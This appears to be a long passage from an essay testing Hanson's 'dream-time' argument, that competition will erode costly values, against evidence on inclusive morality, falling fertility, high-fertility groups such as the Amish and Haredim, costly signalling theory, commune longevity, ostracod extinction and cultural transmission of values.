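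The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) raises a different objection in *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, also printed in Morris's book. According to the LessWrong review, she distinguishes the values a society holds from the values it ought to hold, a distinction that Morris rejects. Her point also applies to Hanson's terms, because showing that a value is non-adaptive, meaning that it reduces its holders' fitness, doesn't settle whether they are right to hold it.

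### Inclusive morality as a luxury good

Inclusive morality extends moral concern to people outside one's own group. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call it a "luxury good" because they expect it to become widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved.

Buchanan and Powell compare hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while they are developing. The armour slows the flea down and uses energy, so a flea that grows it only when necessary does better than one that always does. Buchanan and Powell suggest that hostility similarly protects people from attack and disease, but makes them lose trade, marriage partners and allies. If they are right, people will become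 more hostile if they grow up with signs of threat, such as infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. They add that the response varies by degree, and that security makes inclusion possible but does not guarantee it.

Buchanan and Powell cite a correlation across cultures between infectious disease and in-group bias, which fits the theory but cannot establish the cause. They also cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat strangers fairly. This shows that fairness varies with social conditions, but not how the differences arose. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that norms of fairness spread through cultural selection in societies with strong institutions for cooperation.

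Abundance can also change dispositions through genetic selection, as their discussion of apes shows. Chimpanzees live on scarce, scattered food, and groups often raid and kill their neighbours. Bonobos have plentiful food and are relatively peaceful. They also have the smaller teeth and shorter faces typical of domesticated animals, which suggests that they evolved to be less aggressive after splitting from chimpanzees. Feeding a chimpanzee well would therefore not necessarily make it as gentle as a bonobo. The comparison also suggests that abundance can make gentleness adaptive, whereas in Hanson's argument abundance mainly lets people hold values that put them at a competitive disadvantage.

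Culture can slow the response down. Herders from lawless regions, where a reputation for violence deterred thieves, settled much of the American South. Buchanan and Powell argue that the herders' code of honour persisted there long after it had stopped being useful. They think migration from the North probably contributed to the changes that did occur. If so, the region's average values shifted partly because its population changed.

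*Butchering Benevolence* argues that Buchanan and Powell still concede too much to evolutionary conservatives, who think our inherited psychology severely limits how inclusive morality can become. If the paper is right, inclusive values may depend less on comfort than the luxury-good theory implies.

### Changing minds and being outgrown

Flexible response and selection can change a society's average values by the same amount at very different speeds. Suppose 600 people in a community of 1,000 hold inclusive values and 400 do not. If a famine makes 200 of the inclusive people turn against outsiders, the inclusive share falls from 60 to 40 per cent within a year or so. If nobody changes their mind, but the less inclusive group grows one percentage point faster each year, the same fall takes about 81 years. Flexible response does not require people to differ at the start, since a famine could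 push everyone in the same direction.

The two mechanisms also respond to different conditions. In the two-owner case, the spender keeps getting richer, so if only hardship changed values, the spender would never stop caring about paintings. Selection would still reduce the spender's share of total wealth. If incomes fell to subsistence, flexible response could make nearly everyone give up costly values within a generation, long before other people's wealth had outgrown theirs.

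A rich owner's values might still change out of fear. Buchanan and Powell argue that inclusive values can erode if people believe harsh conditions have returned, even if they have not, and that powerful people sometimes benefit from spreading that belief. An owner who lived in complete comfort and had lost only relative position might still feel threatened by a rival that had grown a hundred times larger. The owner might then give up values that slowed growth in order to catch up.

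People's flexible responses to hardship are easier to reverse than changes caused by selection. People who turned against outsiders during a famine may change back when it ends, but a group that has been outgrown does not regain its share just because food is plentiful again. If Hanson is right that rich people are returning to forager values, those values survived some ten thousand years of farming, mostly near subsistence. That is evidence against the claim that competition erases values, because farming seems to have suppressed egalitarian habits without removing the disposition behind them. It is less reassuring about the distant future, when Hanson expects our descendants to redesign their own minds. Selection among those minds could remove the disposition too, and wealth would then not bring the values back.

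## Low fertility as present evidence

If wealth lets people live by values that leave them with fewer descendants, family size is an obvious place to look for evidence, because children are easy to count. Most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could feed and house. Fertility has fallen a lot since Hanson used it as his leading example in 2009, but much of the recent fall has been in countries that are not rich.

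### The latest figures

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime if this year's birth rates at each age never changed. In rich countries, a rate of about 2.1 keeps the population constant without migration. Worldwide, the required rate is about 2.2, partly because more children die young in poor countries.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, conclude that humanity has probably fallen narrowly below replacement fertility for the first time. According to a news summary, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they put the world rate for 2026 at no more than 2.19, compared with the UN's central projection of 2.23. Their figure is lower because they used newer birth counts from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines. The difference is smaller than the likely error in the data,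 so they do not insist on the year the rate fell below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier named 2023 in an interview with Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

The two forecasts diverge much more over the coming decades. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the latest revision in October 2026, projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056 if present trends continue. Recent birth counts support the lower forecast. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that 37 countries together recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

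More than two-thirds of people now live in countries with below-replacement fertility, according to the Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*. The table gives some national rates for 2025. The South Korean rate is from The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026), the Singaporean rate is from Aris, and the American rate is from a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by To Vima. The rest are from the news summary of *Terra Incognita*.

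| Country | Children per woman, 2025 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 |
| Thailand | 0.87 |
| Singapore | 0.87 |
| Colombia | 1.01 |
| Iran | 1.35 |
| Mexico | 1.51 |
| Brazil | 1.52 |
| United States | 1.57 |

Thailand and Colombia are much poorer than the United States, so wealth does not explain the order of this list. If wealth mattered most, Americans should have smaller families than Thais. The abstract of *Terra Incognita*, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), describes a fall in fertility concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. These facts complicate Hanson's example but do not refute it, because Thais and Colombians also live far above subsistence and so are free to have fewer children than would maximise their descendants.

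High costs could keep families small even if people wanted large ones. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, review the evidence and attribute the decline mainly to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, yet its fertility rate fell from 0.97 to 0.87 in 2025. But South Korea's rate has risen from a low of 0.72 in 2023, which The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026) attributes to a post-pandemic boost and government policies. So costs probably matter somewhat, though less than changed priorities if Kearney and Levine are right.

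### Do small families leave fewer descendants?

Having few children might still be the best way to have many descendants. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay about as many eggs as they can successfully raise, because the chicks in a larger brood would go hungry and fewer in total would survive. Parents in a modern economy might face a similar trade-off if children with more schooling and money found it easier to start families of their own. But the advantage would have to be large. A couple with two children will have more grandchildren than a couple with four only if their children have, on average, more than twice as many children each.

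In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used a survey of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether some moderate number of children gave a man the most grandchildren. Children from larger families did get less education and earn less, but this disadvantage was far too small to offset their greater number. Men with more children generally had more grandchildren.

Two generations may be too few for the benefits of a good start to show up. In 2012, Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a longer study of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, using national records to trace their descendants. Across four generations, descendants of small families did better at school, were more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off. But small families did not have more descendants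 in the long run, and the number of children someone had strongly predicted how many later descendants they would have.

These studies are good evidence that small families lower reproductive fitness in rich, peaceful societies, but they cannot show what would happen in a disaster. Sweden had no famine during the period, and perhaps educated families with savings would survive one when large, poor families did not. If such disasters were frequent and severe enough, having few children could leave a family with more descendants after many centuries. Nobody has shown that this happens, and a family that halves in size each generation would have to be far better at surviving to compensate.

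### Could selection make families larger again?

If children tend to want families like the ones they grew up in, low fertility should eventually rise. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in "The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future" (2019). The UN's projection method assumes that fertility in countries with already low birth rates will move towards a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with a model in which people partly inherit their fertility. In their projections, fertility in these countries tends to rise, and world population grows larger than the UN expects.

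The breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a herd will change, shows how this works:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability here is the fraction of parents' difference from the average that reappears in their children. The selection differential is how far the parents of the next generation, counted once for each child, differ from the average adult. In a population where women have 1.6 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, the average child has a mother with about 2.7 children, because large families contribute many children and childless women contribute none. The selection differential is therefore about 1.1. If heritability is 0.2, an illustrative figure, fertility rises by about 0.2 per generation. It would reach roughly 2.2 after three generations, or about ninety years, and the population would stop shrinking.

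That calculation assumes nothing else changes. But world fertility fell by about one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, roughly a generation, according to UN figures. Other causes therefore lowered fertility about five times as fast as selection raises it in the example. These causes may also be acting faster than they used to. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) finds that countries whose birth and death rates began to fall later completed the change much more quickly.

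Fertility cannot fall forever, though. Once it stops falling, even a weak inherited tendency towards larger families will start to raise it, unless something new holds it down. Collins and Page's case is therefore stronger for the next few centuries than for the next few decades. *Terra Incognita* covers 236 countries and territories and finds a long-term downward trend in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any of the 219.

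Near-term forecasts differ mostly in how much fertility recovers, and even the higher ones show little recovery. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares a machine-learning forecast with the UN's for 44 populations that had fertility rates below 1.5 in 2023. In 2038, 35 of them are still below 1.5 in the UN's central projection, and all 44 are in the machine-learning forecast, although their average rises slightly in the latter. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, found that few researchers had made numerical projections beyond 2100 and that none had included a rebound to replacement level, so they added scenarios with one.

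Heritability can also change. In "Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition" (2020), the economist Tom Vogl used surveys from developing countries to show that the link between how many siblings a woman has and how many children she has grows stronger as fertility declines. One likely reason is that when nearly everybody has many children, differences in family size depend a lot on health and luck, which daughters need not share with their mothers. When people can choose, differences in what they want have more effect. This fits C. G. Darwin's prediction that contraception would cause selection for the wish to have children, and it suggests that heritability measured before birth control would be too low for the present. But the link could also arise without a shared wish for children, since daughters of large families may have less schooling or live in the same villages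 as their mothers.

In 2022, Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied to the rebound argument in "Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth". They accept that children resemble their parents to some extent, but object that many children of large families have small ones, and that fertility has been falling even in groups known for large families. A group that has many children will still not take over if it loses enough of them to the surrounding culture.

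### What a high-fertility group needs in order to grow

A model with two groups makes this objection precise. Suppose a high-fertility group has a growth factor *g* per generation, which is roughly its number of children per woman divided by 2.1. A fraction *k* of the children stay in the group and have large families in turn. The rest leave and have small families like everyone else. If nobody joins from outside, the number of people in the group, *H*, changes like this:

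*H*(next generation) = *g* × *k* × *H*(this generation)

The group grows only if *g* × *k* is greater than 1. If women in one group have six children each and 85 per cent of the children stay, *g* is 2.86 and *g* × *k* is 2.43. If women in a second group have three children each and 60 per cent stay, *g* is 1.43 and *g* × *k* is 0.86, so the second group shrinks even though its families are well above replacement size.

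| Generation | Six children, 85% stay | Three children, 60% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,429 | 857 |
| 3 | 14,300 | 630 |
| 5 | 84,500 | 463 |
| 10 | 7.1 million | 214 |

Now suppose that each group lives among a million people who have 1.5 children per woman. Without newcomers, this majority would shrink to about 35,000 after ten generations. The second group would lose almost four-fifths of its members over the same period, but its share of the total would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. A group can therefore gain share even if *g* × *k* is below 1, as long as everyone else is shrinking faster.

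After ten generations, nearly all of the roughly 1.8 million people outside the first group are people who left it or their descendants. From then on, there are about four people inside the group for every one outside. Small-family values never disappear in this model, because some children of large families keep adopting them. This is a problem for the claim that only adaptive values will remain, at least while some children of the fastest-growing groups keep leaving. The group could prevent this by getting better at keeping its children, and selection would favour subgroups that did so.

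The Amish, a Christian group in North America who live mostly without cars or mains electricity, closely resemble the first case. They commonly have six or more children, and by most estimates at least 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* puts their number at about 5,000 in 1920 and 280,000 in 2013, and Elizabethtown College's Young Center estimated about 400,000 in 2024. Their numbers grew by an average of more than 4 per cent a year up to 2013 and have grown by a little over 3 per cent a year since. The model gives about 3 per cent a year if a generation is thirty years. If the Amish kept growing at their recent rate, they would outnumber the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

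The Hutterites, who farm in communal colonies and were one of Hanson's examples, show how much a group's fertility can fall. They grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, when women who had finished having children had more than ten on average. By the end of the century, Hutterite women were having around half as many, and more of them were marrying late or using birth control. Five children per woman is still well above what growth requires, and the group's numbers would fall only if more than half of the children left. The Mormons, another of Hanson's examples, support his argument less now than in 2009. Fertility in Utah, where they make up roughly half the population, has fallen below replacement.

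Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a larger group and make up about 14 per cent of its population. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Haredi women had about 7.5 children each in the early 2000s and about 6.4 in the early 2020s. If 85 per cent of their children stay Haredi, the group will keep growing until births fall to about 2.5 per woman. At the recent pace of decline, that would take about another sixty years, and there would then be several times as many Haredim as today.

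So Arenberg and colleagues are right that fertility is falling in groups like the Amish and Haredim, but both remain far above the level at which they would stop growing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also treat religion as the most likely exception to the general decline. In their concluding remarks, reposted by Sawyer (2026) in *New Paper*, they guess that very religious societies are probably the only ones that will sustain even 1.8 children per woman. That guess is about whole societies, and a small group within a society can have much higher fertility. It is harder to know whether the Amish and Haredim can maintain their birth rate and keep their children in the community once they are too numerous to live apart from everyone else.

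If high-fertility groups such as the Amish and Haredi Jews can sustain their growth, many of their other customs will spread along with large families. Amish children learn to dress plainly and raise barns as well as to want children, and Haredi boys spend years studying the Talmud. Selection on family size favours the whole way of life that produces large families, including parts that do nothing to increase births. A world full of Amish would have lost many of today's values, but its people would still care about things other than growth.

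### Descendants and wealth

The Swedish study comes closest to measuring reproductive and resource fitness together. On average, people from small families had richer descendants but no more of them. Richer descendants do not necessarily mean higher resource fitness, which depends on the total wealth that a value's holders control. For example, ten descendants with 100 units each control less in total than fifty with 30 units each.

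In the two-group model, the group that keeps 85 per cent of its children grows 3.4-fold per generation relative to a majority with 1.5 children per woman, or about 39-fold over three generations, not counting those who leave. For the majority to keep its share of total wealth, its wealth per person would have to grow about four percentage points a year faster than the group's for ninety years. That is a very large gap to sustain if most income comes from work, because each extra child is also an extra worker.

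A gap that large is easier to imagine if most income comes from capital. A fortune can double however many heirs its owner has, and a larger number of heirs are likely to spend more of it. A childless investor's fund may grow faster than the combined wealth of a hundred farming families.

Some fast-growing groups also depend on other people's wealth. Only about half of Haredi men have jobs, because many study religious texts full time, and their families rely partly on wives' earnings and state benefits. If other Israelis stopped paying for these benefits, Haredim might have to work more or have fewer children. The Amish support themselves, but their schooling normally ends after eighth grade, which keeps them out of many of the best-paid jobs. Both groups have so far had high reproductive fitness but modest wealth, although a group that doubles every twenty years or so can gain a good deal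 of wealth through numbers alone.

Low fertility therefore supports the first step of the dream-time argument, but only as it concerns reproductive fitness. Billions of people now live by values that leave them with fewer descendants than they could have had, and the studies in New Mexico and Sweden found no later gain in numbers to make up for it. The growth of the Amish and Haredim shows that selection can act on such values within a few generations, at least where most children stay in the community. But birth rates don't show how values affect the growth of wealth. If two couples each stop at one child, and one spends the savings on travel while the other invests them, the second couple's wealth will grow faster.

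## Costly signals and sexual selection: when waste helps its holder

The couple who spend their savings on travel may get back more than they spent if the travel impresses people who later hire them or lend them money. The same could be true of money spent on art, ritual or gifts. The first step of the dream-time argument fails for any value that brings its holders at least as much as they spend on it. Hanson himself explains much of modern life as signalling, though he thinks people in rich countries now do more of it than benefits them.

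### How a costly signal can pay

Employers usually cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. The economist Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* how they could judge this from an applicant's education, even if it taught nothing useful for the job.

In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2. A year of study costs the less productive workers 1 unit in money and effort. It costs the more productive workers only half a unit, because they find studying easier. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for at least a year and a half, and 1 to everybody else.

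| | Pay without study | Pay with study | Cost of study | Left after studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive worker | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More productive worker | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The more productive workers study because they gain 0.25 by doing so, while the less productive workers don't because they would lose 0.5. Employers then find that their educated workers do produce 2, so they have no reason to change what they pay. Any requirement between one and two years would separate the two groups. If it were less than one year, everyone would study, and if it were more than two, nobody would.

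The signal works only because studying costs the two groups different amounts. If a year and a half of study cost everyone 0.75, all the workers would do it and employers would learn nothing. The workers don't have to know they are signalling. Spence notes that they may only see that education leads to better pay. A student who loved Latin poetry for its own sake would send the same signal.

Signalling can be the best choice for each person who does it and still leave everyone worse off than if nobody signalled. If a quarter of workers are less productive and employers can't tell which ones, everyone earns the average, 1.75. Once employers judge workers by their education, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive keep 1.25 after the cost of their education. No worker can avoid the loss by refusing to study, because employers would take the refusal as a sign of low productivity.

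In *Mate Selection*, the zoologist Zahavi (1975) proposed something similar for animals. A peacock's tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch. A peahen cannot inspect his health directly, but if he has survived with a long tail, he has passed a test that a weaker male would probably have failed. Zahavi called such traits handicaps. He thought they would evolve only as long as females gained more from knowing a male's quality than they lost by mating with a handicapped one.

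Zahavi thought generosity might work in the same way. Many adult sea birds have black and white plumage that stands out when they dive, so other birds notice and come to share the fish. Young birds, even at two years old, have dull plumage and keep their catch to themselves. Zahavi suggested, without claiming to have shown it, that only a bird that is good at finding food may be able to attract others to it and still get enough to eat, and that conspicuous plumage may therefore win the bird a better mate.

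Early mathematical models of Zahavi's idea failed, mainly because choosy females had sons who inherited the handicap. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, built a model that worked by letting each male adjust his display to his own condition. Grafen reasoned that females would ignore a display unrelated to quality, so any display they still respond to must be fairly reliable. A male could then look better than he is by displaying a little more, so extra display must harm him enough to deter him. Since better males do display more, extra display must harm them less relative to what they gain.

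In Grafen's worked example, a male's quality is his chance of surviving to breed if he displays as little as possible. The worst males have a 20 per cent chance, and a male's number of mates rises with the cube of the quality females see in him. A male who starts with an 80 per cent chance of survival will display so much that his chance falls to about 21 per cent, barely above the worst males' chance. Display still benefits him, because if he survives he gets 64 times as many mates as the worst male. If females become choosier, so that the number of mates rises with the fourth power of quality, he displays so much that his chance of survival falls to about 14 per cent.

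### Is it the waste that makes a signal honest?

Zahavi believed that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and he eventually proposed a special kind of selection that favours waste. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) reject this. They cite Richard Dawkins's objection that, on Zahavi's logic, males should evolve to have one leg and one eye. They also argue that Grafen and other biologists misread his model. In the model, a weak male stays honest because of what he would lose by exaggerating. What a strong male loses by displaying honestly is a separate matter, and selection will tend to minimise that loss.

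Imagine two merchants, one reliable and one not, who can each sponsor a town festival for 10 units. Sponsorship attracts new customers, who assume that sponsors are reliable. The reliable merchant keeps these customers and earns 15 from them. The unreliable one loses them after the first bad delivery and earns 6. Sponsorship costs both the same, but only the reliable merchant earns enough from it to make a profit.

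Now suppose the merchants can offer a written guarantee to refund the price of any faulty goods. The guarantee costs the reliable merchant almost nothing, since few customers claim, but it would ruin the unreliable one. So a guarantee can be as convincing as a festival without being wasteful. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in a broad class of models, an honest signal can have any cost in equilibrium, and can even benefit the sender before anyone responds to it.

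Some biologists accept at least part of this critique. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, agrees that Zahavi used "handicap" for several distinct ideas, some of them incompatible with Darwinian logic. Using computer simulations, Kane and Zollman (2015) found in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* that less wasteful, partly honest signals were much more likely to evolve than handicaps when both were possible.

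This critique weakens the dream-time argument in one way and supports it in another. Extravagant spending that wins a mate or a customer helps the spender compete, so competition does not select against it. But competition does favour the cheapest signal that still convinces people. If customers trust a cheaper guarantee as much as a festival, the merchant who offers guarantees will outgrow the one who pays for festivals, and the town will have fewer festivals.

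Penn and Számadó raise a related question about the work of Thorstein Veblen, the economist who coined the term "conspicuous consumption" in 1899. Veblen argued that the rich buy luxuries to prove that they are rich, but he didn't explain why they don't buy something useful that the poor couldn't afford either. A magnate who built a profitable canal would show off as much wealth as one who gave balls, and would also earn the canal's income. If magnates keep giving balls despite this advantage, balls must show something that canals don't, such as taste or good connections, or the audience must happen to like balls.

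### Runaway tastes and the mating mind

A wasteful ornament can help its holder just because others like it. The geneticist Ronald Fisher argued in the early twentieth century that a preference and an ornament can drive each other to extremes. Suppose peacocks with slightly longer tails are at first a little healthier, so hens that prefer them do well. Their sons inherit the long tails, and their daughters inherit the preference. As the preference spreads, a long tail becomes an advantage simply because hens like it, and a hen that mates with a short-tailed male will have sons that few hens want.

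Suppose a plain male has a 50 per cent chance of living to breed and then finds one mate, for an average of 0.5 mates. A longer tail cuts his chance to 40 per cent but wins him 1.5 mates if he lives, for an average of 0.6, so longer tails spread. A still longer tail cuts his chance to 30 per cent and wins him 1.8 mates, for an average of 0.54, so tails stop growing. But if hens' preference for long tails has become stronger and the longest tails now win 2.2 mates, the average rises to 0.66 and tails start growing again. The process ends when no possible gain in mates could make up for the loss of survival.

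Zahavi doubted that Fisher's process could go far. He argued that hens judge males on several traits at once, and that a hen that ignored an ornament no longer linked to health would get a better mate. Later models showed that the process can work, but they did not explain why the preference arises in the first place. Penn and Számadó compare the process to shoppers buying best-sellers because they are best-sellers. If some human tastes spread this way, competition could preserve a taste that is useful only because other people share it, and luck would determine which taste that was.

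The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied both Fisher's and Zahavi's ideas to people in *The Mating Mind* (2000). He argued that art, music, humour and much of morality evolved partly as courtship displays. A brain depends on many genes, so a witty talker or a skilled carver is unlikely to carry many harmful mutations. Kindness suggests that someone has resources to spare and will make a good parent. If Miller is right, our ancestors kept making art because it helped them compete for mates.

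Miller supported this with counts of jazz albums, paintings and books. Men produced far more of them than women, mostly in early adulthood, when competition for mates is strongest. But women had much less chance to record albums or exhibit paintings, and young men also compete for money and rank.

The main objection to Miller is that men and women are too much alike. Where females do most of the choosing, as among peafowl, males have the ornaments and females are plain. Yet women are about as musical, talkative and morally concerned as men. People also sing to babies, carve statues for gods and tell stories to their grandchildren, none of which is courtship. Miller answers that men are choosy about long-term partners too, so both sexes evolved to display. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to tell apart from its rivals. Art might equally have evolved to impress allies or to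 bind groups together, or it might be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other reasons.

For the dream-time argument, whether the rewards of art still increase fitness may matter more than whether its audience was mates or allies, since either could have rewarded artists. Before contraception, a musician with many lovers would probably have had many children. Today the same musician may have none, so a talent can attract lovers without increasing reproductive fitness. It could still raise resource fitness if admirers bring money.

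### Costly rules and the survival of communes

Signals can also hold a group together. Members of nineteenth-century American communes shared their work and its proceeds, so a lazy member ate as well as a hard-working one. Strict rules should keep out people who will not work, because a sincere member minds such rules less than someone who only wants free room and board. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) therefore expected stricter communes to last longer. To test this, they used historical records of 83 communes to count the costly requirements that each imposed, such as giving up alcohol, handing over property or remaining celibate.

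Religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements as secular ones, and the stricter religious communes lasted longer. Among secular communes, strictness made no clear difference. This fits Penn and Számadó's view better than Zahavi's. If sacrifice alone kept members honest, giving up alcohol should have helped socialist communes as much as religious ones. Perhaps it helped religious communes because believers thought God wanted it, which made the rule easier for sincere members to follow than for insincere ones.

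The evidence has weaknesses. A commune that survives for fifty years has more time to add rules than one that collapses after two, and it probably leaves better records, so some of the strictness may be a result of long survival. Religion also doesn't seem to protect communes everywhere. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, studied 454 modern American communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on survival after 1995 once they controlled for other factors. A commune's size, age and ownership of its land did matter. The study tested religion rather than strictness, so strict rules might still have helped.

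Demanding rules could also explain some of the success of groups like the Amish. In the two-group model of fertility, a group whose women have six children each, 60 per cent of whom stay, grows by a factor of 1.71 per generation. If the group then adopts rules that reduce births to five per woman but persuade 85 per cent of the children to stay, it grows by a factor of 2.02, because the higher retention more than makes up for the lost births.

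But a commune can survive for a long time without its values spreading. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, have lasted for more than two centuries and had several thousand members at their height. Celibacy was an excellent way to show commitment, but it gave them no descendants, so they had to replace every member who died with a convert or an adopted child. Only a handful of Shakers are left.

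### Male investment and extinction in ostracods

A trait that helps individuals compete for mates may harm their species. Fossils can rarely be used to test this, because palaeontologists usually cannot tell males from females. Ostracods, tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell, are an exception. In one large group, the male's shell is longer for its height than the female's, probably to make room for sexual organs that can fill a third of his body. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation between investment in sexual traits and valve sexual dimorphism in Cyprideis*, tested this explanation by comparing shells with genitals in living species. The larger males were relative to females, the larger their genitals tended to be, and the link was strongest for the sperm pump.

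Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, measured the difference between the sexes in 93 species that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. They recorded which rock layers contained each species. A species can be missing from a layer because it had died out or because no specimens were preserved, so they used a statistical method that estimates the probability of each separately. Biologists use the same method to track tagged animals that they don't see every year.

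The species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, compared with 0.06 for those with the lowest. These rates correspond to expected lifespans of 1.6 million and 15.5 million years. Widespread species were less likely to die out, but this did not explain the difference in extinction rates. Fossils from Alabama gave similar results.

Unlike peacocks' tails, these ostracods' large shells probably reflect competition between males' sperm after mating rather than display to females beforehand. Extra sperm uses resources that could have gone into survival, and it doesn't benefit the population as a whole. But a male who invested less in sperm would leave fewer offspring, so selection within the species would not remove the waste. Similarly, a worker in Spence's model who stopped studying while others continued would lose out.

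Other evidence is mixed. Martins and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which sexual selection helped populations adapt, and others in which it did not. Studies of wild populations have found either a higher risk of extinction or no effect. In *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) found that ostracod species with very high male investment became much rarer after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, but so did those with very low investment. The move away from high investment came mostly from evolution within surviving genera, so lineages can sometimes reduce a costly trait without dying out.

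Strict rules probably helped communes by producing members who would work, which the whole group needed. The ostracods' sperm pumps only decided which males fathered the next generation. Human displays can likewise benefit the whole group or only affect competition within it. If families in one country must hold ruinously expensive weddings to keep their standing, the country may fall behind a neighbour where weddings are modest. But it may pull ahead if its costly ceremonies make soldiers or business partners trust each other.

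### Which costly values would last

In the two-owner case, the spender's paintings earn nothing. But the spender might lend them to museums and meet better business partners as a result. If this raises the spender's return from 5 to 6.25 per cent, the spender can spend a fifth of it on art and still grow as fast as the reinvestor. At any higher return, the spender's share of total wealth rises. Public art, visible generosity and demanding rituals could therefore survive competition, but values that nobody sees would be much less likely to. Caring for a disabled brother, for example, brings the spender no such benefit unless friends hear of it and trust the spender more.

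A costly signal helps its holder only while an audience has something to offer and rewards the signal, and that can end. If employers learned to test ability in an afternoon, they would stop paying for diplomas. Customers might come to prefer guarantees to sponsored festivals. An owner might grow so rich and self-sufficient that they no longer needed anyone's good opinion. Tastes can also change, so even if competition always preserved some kind of costly display, it might not preserve painting.

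People who love art for its own sake may be the most convincing patrons while there are guests to impress, since guests can often tell them from social climbers. But they will keep buying paintings after the guests stop coming, when a patron who bought only to impress would stop. From then on they will lose share, as the spender did in the original example.

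## Whether culture passes on the values that help their holders

The second step of the dream-time argument, that values pass to those who later control resources, is easiest to believe if children take after their parents and heirs take after whoever left them a fortune. But people also learn values from teachers, friends and strangers they admire, so a value can become more common even while its holders have fewer children or less money than everyone else. For example, a patron who keeps buying paintings after the guests stop coming loses wealth relative to other owners, but nephews, pupils and readers of the patron's memoirs may learn to love paintings without inheriting any money.

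### Learning from parents, teachers and peers

Researchers who study cultural evolution distinguish three routes of transmission. In vertical transmission, children learn from their parents. In oblique transmission, they learn from other people of an older generation, such as teachers or priests. In horizontal transmission, people learn from others of their own generation. A girl might learn from her mother that a good life includes many children, from a teacher that it includes a degree, and from her friends which contraceptive to use.

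Vertical transmission works much like genetic inheritance, since parents can pass a value only to as many children as they have, whereas a childless teacher can pass one to a thousand pupils. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, therefore expects new traits to spread faster when people learn them from peers or from adults other than their parents.

People also copy selectively, but Richerson and Boyd (2004) argue in *Not by Genes Alone* that the features that make culture useful also lead people to adopt harmful habits. A young hunter cannot easily tell which of the best hunter's habits make him successful, so he does well to copy them all, including some that are useless or harmful. Hanson's post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* describes an experiment from the book that shows how indiscriminate such copying can be. People who had just heard an expert's opinion of student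 activism tended to voice similar opinions, and it made no difference whether the speaker was an expert on activism or on the Ming dynasty.

Richerson and Boyd explain low fertility in the same way. In modern economies, people who put off marriage and children to train for well-paid, prestigious jobs are more likely to get them. They then become the managers, politicians and teachers whom others imitate. Colleran observes that people have more reason to compete for prestige than for parenthood, since most people can become parents but only one can be chief executive. Richerson and Boyd see the Amish and Hutterites as evidence for their explanation. These groups are fairly wealthy but still have large families, because their customs shut out the influences that lowered fertility elsewhere.

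### Descendants, wealth and imitators

In *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model*, Boyd and Richerson (1976) reasoned that natural selection acts on cultural traits as well as on genes, and that selection on culture can favour different behaviour from selection on genes. A child receives genes at conception, in equal parts from each parent, but acquires culture over many years, perhaps more from one parent than the other, and often from people who are not relatives. A cultural trait can therefore spread by making its holders spend less effort on children and more on pupils. They offer celibate priesthoods as a possible example.

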